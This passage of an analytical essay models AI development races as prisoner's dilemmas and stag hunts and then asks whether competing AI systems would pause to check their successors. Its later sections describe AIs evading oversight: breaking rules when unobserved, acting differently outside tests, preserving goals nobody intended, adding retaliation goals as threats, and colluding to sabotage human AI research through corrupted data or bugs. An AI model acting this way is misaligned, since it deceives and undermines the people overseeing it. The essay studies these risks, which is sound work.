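Rushing scores higher in both columns, so each developer rushes, no matter what it expects the other to do. Each ends up with 40 instead of the 49 it would have had if neither had rushed, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% instead of 2%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each gain by betraying the other, though both would do better if neither did. Promises not to rush don't help much, because a developer gains 23 by breaking its promise if the other keeps its own.

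### When trust would be enough

Now suppose rushed systems are much more dangerous and cause a catastrophe half the time. A lone rusher's payoff falls to 45, which is less than the 49 it would get by redesigning along with its rival. But if the rival rushes, rushing still yields 25 and redesigning only 9.8, so each developer now does best by making the same choice as the other.

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, though each could catch a hare alone. A developer in a stag hunt rushes only if it isn't confident enough that its rival will redesign, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would rush even if it were certain of that. At a 50% risk, redesigning is the better choice if the developer thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to do the same.

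When the risk from rushing passes about 46%, a lone rusher gets no more than 49 and the dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If the rival rushes, redesigning is better than rushing too only when the risk is above about 80%. Between those figures, either joint redesign or joint rushing is stable once both developers expect it.

Developers' choices depend on how large they believe the risk is. A developer who thinks it is 20% will rush. A rival who thinks it is 50%, and knows what the first developer believes, will then rush too.

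A redesign that takes less work shortens the lag, so a lone rusher wins less often. If the risk from rushing stays at 20%, joint redesign becomes stable once the lone rusher's chance of winning drops below about 61%. Below about 59%, redesigning is the better choice even if the rival rushes, because the slower developer still wins often enough. The game is a stag hunt only in the narrow range between those two figures. Making the redesign easy enough therefore removes nearly all the need for trust, whereas alarming news about the risk may leave developers in a situation where joint redesign depends on trust.

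### What if a catastrophe is worse than losing?

Most people would consider a catastrophe far worse than losing the race, but in the payoffs so far it is no worse for a developer. Suppose each developer values a catastrophe at −200 instead of 0. Joint redesign is then worth 45 to each, and rushing alone is worth about 36, so the dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

But this fear gives a developer little reason to redesign if its rival is already rushing. The rival will probably win, so the risk of catastrophe is 18.2% even if the developer redesigns, and 20% if it rushes too. For that 1.8-percentage-point reduction to outweigh the lower chance of winning, a catastrophe would have to be about 17 times as bad as the prize is good.

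Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents an extreme version of this reasoning. In Tan's model, players are already in a winner-takes-all race, and the harm from a catastrophe is the same in both players' payoffs and cancels out when each decides whether to wait. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't slow the race. It only widens the "suicide region", Tan's term for the conditions in which players deploy a system although they expect the outcome to be bad overall. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players are deciding whether to start a race and mutual restraint is stable if the danger is greater than the advantage of moving first. Similarly, in the two-developer example, fear of catastrophe can keep developers from abandoning a joint redesign, but it does little to persuade one of them to stop rushing if the other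 doesn't.

The example also assumes that neither developer's choice influences the other's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. If a developer knew that its rival would see it rushing and do the same, it would compare 49 with 40 instead of with 72, and redesigning would be the better choice even at a 20% risk. However, the rival might not notice in time.

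### Cutting corners by degrees

Developers can also compromise on safety a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the first well-known model of this, in which several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each chooses a level of precautions, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

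A team's "enmity", *e*, measures how much it minds losing. At *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who builds a safe AI. At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as in the two-developer example with its original payoffs.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its precautions by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now faces an extra risk *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

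*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or full precautions if this comes to more than 1.

The parameter *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. Doubling *μ* instead has the same effect. A redesign with a lower penalty would in effect raise *μ*, since a team would gain less by skipping it.

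### The prize and the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), gives the most detailed estimate of how much a race adds to the danger. In its model, three laboratories each spend 5% of their compute on safety research and choose how to split the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

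A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys what all of them have at stake. Part of the danger comes from having a capable model in use, and builds up month by month. The rest comes from each step to a stronger model with unknown properties. Safety research reduces both. A laboratory that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge usually lowers the risk by more than the extra exposure raises it. If the laboratories learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only add risk, and even a common rule would not slow them. Delaying for a redesign is likewise worthwhile because people use the time to make the system safer.

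The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by 2.5. A laboratory with a year's lead over two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three start level.

Gan then asks how much a month's delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe before a laboratory accepts it. Gan measures this risk by cumulative hazard, *H*, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ, where *e* is here the usual mathematical constant. Under a common rule that binds all three laboratories, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers *H* by at least 0.0025, which is just enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if it lowers *H* by at least 0.083, or 33 times as much. About 0.005 of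 the difference arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The other 0.075 arises because a laboratory that waits gives its rivals a better chance at the prize.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
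| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Under the common rule, the laboratories nearly stop capability research, but the takeoff still ends after 69 months because their compute doubles every six months. If the rule is allowed to delay them by only a year, more than half of the original risk remains.

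The contest and the laboratories' disregard for each other's losses reinforce each other. Ending the contest first, by making the prize independent of speed, closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory already counts all the danger its own research adds, ending the contest closes only 39% of the gap. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

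One laboratory can do little by itself. If it cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Extra spending on safety also achieves little without a limit on speed. When Gan makes every laboratory spend 25% of its compute on safety, they raise capability research to 75%, and the risk is still about 54%. Gan likewise expects that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it leaves speed to each company.

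The laboratories in Gan's model choose a speed rather than a design, but one can use the same payoffs to judge a redesign. The 75% risk corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. If a redesign delayed one laboratory by six months, it would be worth it only if it removed about 0.5 of hazard, or more than a third of the danger from that laboratory's system. If all three laboratories took the same delay together, removing about 1% of the danger would be enough. With a hundredfold penalty, the lag grows to 2.6 years, and even a perfectly safe design would not be worth it for one laboratory acting alone. If all three accepted that lag together, a redesign would have to remove only about 6% of the danger.

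Gan's contest also roughly shows how the penalty *k* affects the two-developer example. If methods improve sixfold a year, a lone rusher would win about 91% of the time at *k* = 100. At *k* = 10 the figure is 76%, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At *k* = 2 it is just under 59%, and redesigning is slightly better even if the rival rushes. If a head start were twice as valuable as Gan supposes, the rusher would have a 67% chance at *k* = 2, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

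### If everyone published at once

In Gan's model, if every laboratory immediately published all its findings about capabilities, the race would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. No laboratory could get ahead of the others, so speed would no longer improve anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each laboratory's research would also move everyone forward, so each would bear all the extra danger it caused instead of a third of it.

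The two-developer example supports part of this. If publication gave both developers an even chance of winning, a developer that rushed alone would get 40, less than the 49 it would get if both redesigned. But Gan describes an ideal case. A laboratory that publishes a few months late has a head start for those months, and one that keeps some research private still has a reason to race. Published methods also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include. Companies are currently moving toward secrecy, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show. Still, the result suggests that publishing the methods behind a checkable design would help more than keeping them secret, because a rival that can easily copy the design has less to gain from skipping it.

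### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 18 months is not a prediction of the model. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, and calculates how much a head start must be worth for them to choose that split. The 69 months under a common rule is a result of the model, but it depends on these assumptions.

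The calibration fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value for a head start then makes laboratories settle on 50%. A short takeoff concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so going faster avoids more exposure. When Gan keeps the value of a head start fixed instead, laboratories facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff race as fast as they can.

The calibration also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because the laboratories would then spend more than half their compute on capability research even without a contest. The median estimate in surveys of AI researchers is 5–10%, Gan notes, although an estimate for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one for AI in general. At a risk of 25%, the calibration works, but the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The direction of these results is more reliable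 than their size. A developer who worries about rivals will demand much more safety for each month of delay than the industry would if it acted together.

### What rivals can see

Each laboratory in Gan's model chooses one speed and keeps to it, but the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction *v* of the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. Once either firm's does, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment, and a bigger gap can make it more likely.

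A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. If the danger of racing is below (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*), the firms gain more from faster growth than they lose from the danger, and they can't sustain a safe pace. If the danger is above (1 − *v*)*α*, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. Between these limits, racing and keeping a safe pace are both stable, much as in a stag hunt. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *v* = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a danger of 0.9, both firms would prefer the safe pace. But a leader that slows down while its rival races gets a payoff of 0.340 instead of 0.345, so it races too.

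Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, and better checkable designs might be one form of that progress. But racing can remain stable when the danger is modest, even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Pacing also depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. If a new model stays hidden inside a company for a fixed time before it appears in public, a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the middle range of danger, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if this hidden period is short enough. This is a problem for a joint redesign, because a company could show the world a checkable model while using a stronger opaque one in its own research.

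Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model with two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, the risk is 50% if nobody knows how capable anyone is. It rises to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and stays at 67% if each also knows its rival's. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

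The difference comes from whether the players can respond to what they learn. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions once, so knowing how close the race is can only tempt them to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond later, so each knows that the other will notice if it speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's paper seems more realistic for developers who compete again with every new model. It also suggests that outsiders should check what a company is building, not just publish how close its rivals are.

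### How people behave in a small race

These models assume that developers calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports what people did in a simple race for money. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology.

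In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned more points than Safe, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

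A winner could still lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that differed between groups. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions came true. People did not play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Their appetite for risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either. In a group added later, where the maximum risk was 10%, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

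The clearest result is that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, depending on the statistical model. The evidence that falling behind matters is much weaker and comes from analyses the researchers did afterwards. When both players had just played Safe, each step behind raised the odds of Unsafe by about a third in one model (*p* = 0.048) and by about a quarter in another (*p* = 0.113). But if the player had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. The simpler models, which gave race position a single effect for all situations, showed no sign that players who were behind took more risks.

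The paper's title therefore overstates what its data show. The data fit better with people copying their opponent's last move. In a race between laboratories, copying could spread restraint as well as haste, so the first few moves would be important.

But this is weak evidence about how AI companies would behave. The participants played anonymously for at most a few pounds and could not talk to each other, whereas a company has a board, investors, regulators and months to think. In the game, a setback hurt only the winner, but an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Every pair also played under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful.

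### What Anthropic promises to do alone

Anthropic's own safety policy reflects a similar problem. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

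Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It attributes this to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan told Time he doubted that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports.

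In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can pause on its own whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require it. Its six-week training delay in November shows that it sometimes will do so. The policy also includes commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. Such conditional commitments are sensible in a stag hunt, but they leave open how Anthropic would gain that confidence.

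The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticizes version 3.0 of the policy for not addressing a close race against a competitor with weaker safety measures, which thezvi considers the most likely situation. On this reading, Anthropic commits to making a strong argument for safety if it has a significant lead, and to matching competitors whose safety measures are strong. In a close race with a less careful competitor, Anthropic would have a strong reason to rush, as in the two-developer example. A commenter in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that making the promise conditional is a massive change, since readers had understood the original as unconditional.

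A promise protects nobody if the company would have to break it under pressure, and Gan's figures suggest that one laboratory's restraint removes only part of the danger. But a fall from 75% to 57% would still matter a great deal to the public, who have no share in the prize. A firm commitment may also help rivals trust that they won't be slowing down alone.

### Competition can also reward reliability

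In all these models, careful work lowers a developer's chance of winning, but in practice it can sometimes improve that chance. An AI that deletes a customer's files or makes up results is a worse product, and a laboratory that uses an unreliable AI for research loses time to the AI's mistakes. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI arms race* points out that teams that want their systems to work in the real world have a reason to be safe in at least some respects.

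This could change the two-developer example in two ways. If reliability made a checkable system easier to sell or quicker to improve, a developer that rushed alone might win 60% of the time instead of 90%, and joint redesign would become stable. Customers could also make winning with a checkable system more valuable. If such a win were worth about 147 instead of 100, joint redesign would be stable because each developer could expect at least 72 from it. The win would have to be worth just over 400 for a developer to redesign while its rival rushed.

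Competition mostly rewards reliability that buyers can observe. Buyers switch away from an assistant that fails every day, but they can't easily detect a fault that will appear only once, under untested conditions, or one that carries over into the next model. An opaque AI can become more dependable at ordinary work while this kind of risk remains, and the better it gets, the less reason customers have to pay for a different design.

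Developers sometimes compete over safety. After Anthropic published its scaling policy, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, GovAI reports, and these later became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. One company's example can evidently raise the standard for others. But a framework takes weeks or months to write and leaves a company's models as capable as before. Rivals have much less reason to copy a redesign that would put them years behind.

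## Would AI systems competing with each other stop to redesign themselves?

AI systems that chose their own successors could face the same competitive pressure as companies, but they would have an additional reason for caution. An AI that builds a faulty successor may hand everything it controls to a system with different aims, whereas a company that builds a faulty model still has its old aims.

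### Why an AI might want to check its successor

Better algorithms help with almost any goal, so the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, expected nearly every sufficiently powerful AI to try to improve itself. An improvement helps for the rest of the system's existence, but a slight accidental change to its goals does damage for just as long. For example, a system that loves books could end up burning them. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to write down their goals explicitly if their builders had left them implicit in an algorithm. A neural network's goals, if it has any, are somewhere in its weights, so this is close to a prediction that self-improving AI will favor a checkable design.

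An AI without rivals could accept the delay of redesigning itself. Suppose it expects to run for 100 years and could build a successor now with a 90% chance of keeping its goals. If a redesign multiplied its compute needs by a hundred, the delay would be about 2.6 years. If the redesign also guaranteed that the successor kept those goals, the AI would give up 2.6% of its future to avoid a 10% chance of losing nearly all of it. The risk also grows with each generation, so after ten generations at 90% each, the original goals would have only a 35% chance of surviving.

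### The case for holding back

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. He applies the usual reasons people should worry about building a more capable AI to an AI that is considering the same thing. Salib writes of what an AI fears or wants, but his argument requires only that a capable, goal-directed system acts as if it feared or wanted things.

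Suppose people train an AI to make paper clips by rewarding it for each one. The AI can probably copy the reward formula into its successor, but training teaches a system to pursue whatever went along with the reward, which may not be the reward itself. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI learned to open chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. Similarly, the first paper clip AI might have come to value bending metal, while a successor trained on the same reward might discover that casting is faster and come to value that. The successor would make more clips, but the first AI would consider the metal wasted.

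To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own learned goals among billions of weights and build them into the successor. People face the same problem when they try to interpret a network.

In Salib's account, an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor, which means making sure the successor has the intended goals.

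| Order of arrival | What the AI would do | Danger to people at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improve, then pause until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improve without pausing | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Hold back until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Hold back until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improve as soon as it can | High |
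| Align, improve, see risk | Improve as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely, because the abilities seem to build on each other. To see the risk, a system needs to know only that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also needs an advanced grasp of machine learning. Few capable successors would have the right goals, so a system would probably learn to build ones with other goals first. People fit this pattern too, since most can follow the argument, a few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Systems would solve alignment early only if it were easy, and then people could solve it too.

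Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off when AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any say. At that level, they would understand the danger but not yet know how to avoid it. People could use the pause to solve alignment first, or waste it by pushing capabilities further themselves.

An AI might still improve in ways that seem unlikely to change its goals, such as getting faster chips or making short-lived copies of itself. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, though a very large increase in speed might change a system's priorities. Copies could become competitors if each one's goal were to bend as much metal as possible itself. Still, these options suggest that caution would slow self-improvement more than stop it.

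### What the systems of 2026 do

So far, the abilities have arrived in the order Salib expected. GPT-4 could explain the risk, including the risk one AI poses to another, but was not yet very good at machine learning research. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, and alignment remains unsolved. But progress has not levelled off, and METR estimates that it has sped up at Anthropic, mostly because of AI.

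This is consistent with Salib's argument, which excludes AI that people use as a tool for improving AI. Claude still works at people's direction. But the tools Salib had in mind were narrow systems with no awareness of their own situation. Today's models are general and can explain the danger, but they do the work when their developers ask. An agent told to speed up training code will normally rewrite and test it without first considering whether the code will train its replacement.

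The most likely explanation is that a system can understand a risk without having anything at stake. To act on the argument, an AI needs lasting goals that a successor could threaten, and a model may have none beyond its current task. Even if it had such goals, refusing to help build a successor would achieve little, because its developer can retrain it and will probably replace it soon anyway. It might do better to influence its successor than to try to prevent it. The argument for holding back may therefore apply only once AI systems control enough of their own future to have something to protect.

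### The hundredth system

Suppose 100 equally powerful AI systems have reached that point, and 99 hold back while the hundredth builds a stronger successor. If its resources double every month relative to the others', it will have more than the other 99 combined after seven months, and over 90% of the total after ten.

The hundredth system may have made a mistake. If each of the 100 systems has an independent 3% chance of wrongly concluding that it can align a successor, there is a 95% chance that at least one goes ahead. With three systems, the chance is 9%.

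*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a general version of this argument. Natural selection requires variation, retention (later versions resemble earlier ones) and differences in how fast variants spread. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three conditions, because users want different things, designers reuse what worked, and companies copy more capable designs. An AI that is free to break the law when nobody will notice has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will tend to do better. Over many generations, the systems least constrained by their original programmers would improve fastest and drift furthest from what those programmers intended.

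Competition could select against interpretable AI systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an AI that helps people build a more intelligent but less interpretable AI. This weakens human control, so it counts as selfish behaviour in the evolutionary sense, even if the AI doesn't intend to be selfish. If developers and customers reward the extra intelligence, opaque designs will spread even though nobody prefers them for being opaque.

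The argument is weakest in assuming that careless systems build careless successors, which they must do for careless building to spread. A system that doesn't check its successor's goals can't ensure that the successor will be careless too. Most goals would give the successor a reason to be careful, because an AI that cares about some outcome in the world will usually want later systems to care about it as well. A capable AI that is indifferent to its successor's goals would therefore be an unusual rival.

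An AI system could be indifferent to what comes after it, though. Today's agents seem close to this, since they carry out tasks without trying to shape what follows. A system that values having powerful successors of any kind would also be an exception. It would lose nothing if their other goals changed, so it could skip checks that other systems need.

### Can an AI compete now and keep its values for later?

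Whether caution can survive is part of a wider debate about whether values and competition will "decouple", meaning that an AI's success would no longer depend on what it values. The argument for decoupling is that a capable system with almost any goal can see that it needs resources first, so it could compete as ruthlessly as any other system and pursue its own goal later. But this works only if it still has that goal later, and protecting the goal takes effort that a less careful system can put into growth. Colonies are a mixed precedent. Many broke away from the countries that founded them, but some became so influential that they also spread their founders' influence.

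Some checking can spread a goal faster than none. Suppose careless systems double their resources each generation, but each successor has a 70% chance of keeping the goal. On average, the resources serving that goal grow by a factor of 1.4 per generation. Careful systems whose resources grow by a factor of 1.5, with a 99% chance of keeping the goal, do slightly better, at about 1.49. If checking slowed their growth to a factor of 1.3, they would do worse. The best amount of checking therefore depends on how much it slows growth, and so largely on the efficiency penalty *k*.

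Optimists think most of this work has to be done only once. The first AI to align a successor may have to work out a great deal of theory, but afterwards it has that theory, its goals in a clear form, and greater capability. Later checks might then take almost no effort, so selection could favour careless systems for only a handful of generations. Sceptics reply that the problem gets harder as the systems become more capable. A superintelligence could presumably align a human-level mind in minutes, but its own successor would be more capable than it is, and every new architecture might need new theory.

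This disagreement matters a lot for a redesign. Suppose a redesign sets an AI back 15 months. If later checks take no extra time, a system that started with an 18-month lead stays ahead. If each later generation takes two extra months to check, the system loses its lead with the second. A checkable design makes the optimists' view more plausible, because a successor could inherit parts that the AI has already checked. But today's leads of a few months would be too short for even the first redesign, unless self-accelerating research widened them beforehand.

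Continued competition might also do less damage than people fear. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from December 2025, describes the worry that AIs will multiply until fierce competition turns them all into identical maximisers of power and resources. Millidge questions whether competition destroys all other values. Some may help a system compete. Keeping agreements is a likely example, especially if potential partners can tell in advance that the system will keep them.

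### Commitments that a rival can read

Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that a very short program can be enough to make two rivals cooperate. Suppose two AI systems face the prisoner's dilemma from the two-developer example. Each gets 49 if both redesign, 40 if both rush and 72 if it rushes alone. Each submits a program to make its choice, and each program can read the other before choosing. Both submit this one:

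> If the other program is identical to this one, redesign. Otherwise, rush.

The programs match, so both systems redesign and get 49. If one system submits a different program, the other's program finds no match and rushes, so the first system gets at most 40 and can no longer get 72 by rushing alone. Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs that read each other can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

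Rushing also remains stable, because a system gains nothing by being the only one to offer the deal. The program is fragile, since a single extra space in one copy would prevent a match. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses logic to make such cooperation more robust. In a simple version, each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it.

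A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this apparent circularity. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a proof of this existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used a computer to check results of this kind. They also showed that this cautious program defects against a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. The trusting program still cooperates, so being readable gives little protection to a system that trusts its rivals by default.

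Duclaux and colleagues' most important result for opaque AI concerns programs that see only part of each other. They prove that if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to its rival but acts differently, and nobody randomises, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore rush. Testing has this weakness because, if a rival has seen an AI's behaviour only on a set of test cases, the AI can behave differently on any other case without the rival knowing. In the paper's experiments, programs cooperated more when they could see more of each other.

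Seeing each other's opaque weights leaves rivals in much the same position as testing each other does. Salib suggests that AIs might cooperate more easily than people by exposing their code, but notes that the other AI has to be able to understand it. Two exact copies of an opaque network could still use Tennenholtz's program, because comparing files takes no understanding, but rivals with different weights could not. They might instead let a few lines of readable code control each system's compute and make the commitment, which would be far less work than a redesign. This works only if the network can't get around that code.

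AI has become much better at reading ordinary code. In a 2013 tournament, program analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked the models to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

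That might be accurate enough for some commitments. Suppose that, in the example above, each AI redesigns itself if it judges that the other has made the same conditional commitment. If each judgement is independently right more than about 81% of the time, an AI does better by making the commitment than by pretending to and then rushing. But nobody had written the programs in the benchmark to fool these models, and a rival AI would have good reason to try.

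### What a readable system gives away

A rival can also use readable code without cooperating. It could copy the design and get its benefits without most of the delay, or study the code to find situations in which the system fails.

Some evidence suggests that deception brings little advantage when both sides can read each other's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had AI agents write programs for two repeated games. Before each new round, the agents could read their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to use deception where it would help. These agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints, but they did not score substantially better than their opponents. However, all the agents used the same language model, so the result is weak evidence about what a much stronger AI could do to a weaker one.

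Copying is probably a bigger problem for an AI that hopes to stay ahead. Such an AI could reveal only the part that makes the commitment and keep the methods that make it capable secret, but that requires a clear boundary between the two, which today's networks lack. Being copied also has an advantage, because a rival with the same design can make readable commitments in return.

Readable systems can make threats as well as promises. As an exception to the rule that AIs will preserve their goals, Omohundro mentions that a system might deliberately add a goal of retaliating against anyone who harms it, even if doing so badly harmed the system itself, and show its rivals the change as a deterrent. AIs that can trust each other's commitments could also cooperate against people. Salib suggests they might jointly obstruct human efforts to build more capable AI by corrupting data or adding bugs.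 Salib sees a possible benefit in this, but developers would have lost control of their own research.

### One system, a few or many

A simple model shows how the number of rivals affects an AI's choice between redesigning itself and rushing ahead. Suppose *n* equally matched systems compete for influence over the future, and each cares only about the share that ends up serving its own goals. Suppose also that a redesigned successor is certain to keep those goals, while an unchecked one keeps them with probability *q*. If one system rushes while the others redesign, its odds against each of them rise by a factor of *R*.

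If all the systems redesign, each can expect a share of 1/*n*. A system that rushes alone can expect *qR*/(*R* + *n* − 1), so rushing pays if

*q* > (*R* + *n* − 1)/(*nR*).

The table shows the lowest *q* at which this happens. The values of *R* are based on the lag for each penalty *k* when methods improve sixfold a year, and on Gan's assumption that a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds by 2.5. AI systems might gain more or less from a head start than laboratories do, so these figures are only illustrations.

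| Number of systems | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| 2 | 85% | 65% | 55% |
| 3 | 80% | 54% | 40% |
| 10 | 73% | 38% | 19% |
| 100 | 70% | 31% | 10% |

A single dominant system can take the time to redesign itself even at *k* = 100, as long as it doesn't expect a newcomer to catch up or its developer to replace it. People might not benefit, because the AI could choose a design that only it can check and use it to preserve goals that nobody intended.

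With two or three systems, a redesign is viable if the penalty is small or unchecked successors are clearly unreliable. For two systems at *k* = 10, each does better to rush if *q* is above 65% and to redesign if *q* is below 47%, whatever its rival does. Between those figures the game is a stag hunt, and readable commitments could provide the trust needed for joint redesign. They could even make joint redesign stable above 65%, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib also expects the first AIs able to improve themselves to be few, which would make coordination easier.

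With a hundred systems and a hundredfold penalty, an AI would do better to rush even if its successor had an 89% chance of losing its goals. Agreements are also harder to reach with more systems, because any of them might refuse or misjudge the risk. A redesign is then viable only if *k* is close to 1 or if something stops the systems that refuse from growing. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection, but thinks such coordination would have to be unprecedented.

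The number of rivals depends on how many systems choose their successors independently, not on how many copies are running. Anthropic's thousands of internal agents do not each build a successor, because the company decides which model to train next. If AI systems took over that decision at the leading laboratories, there would at first be only a few rivals. The number could grow quickly if developers released the weights of models that can improve themselves, since each downloaded and modified copy could then start its own line of successors.

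## What agreement would let checkable designs win?

A common rule could spare a developer from having to trust its rivals. The people who draft one would have to settle five matters:

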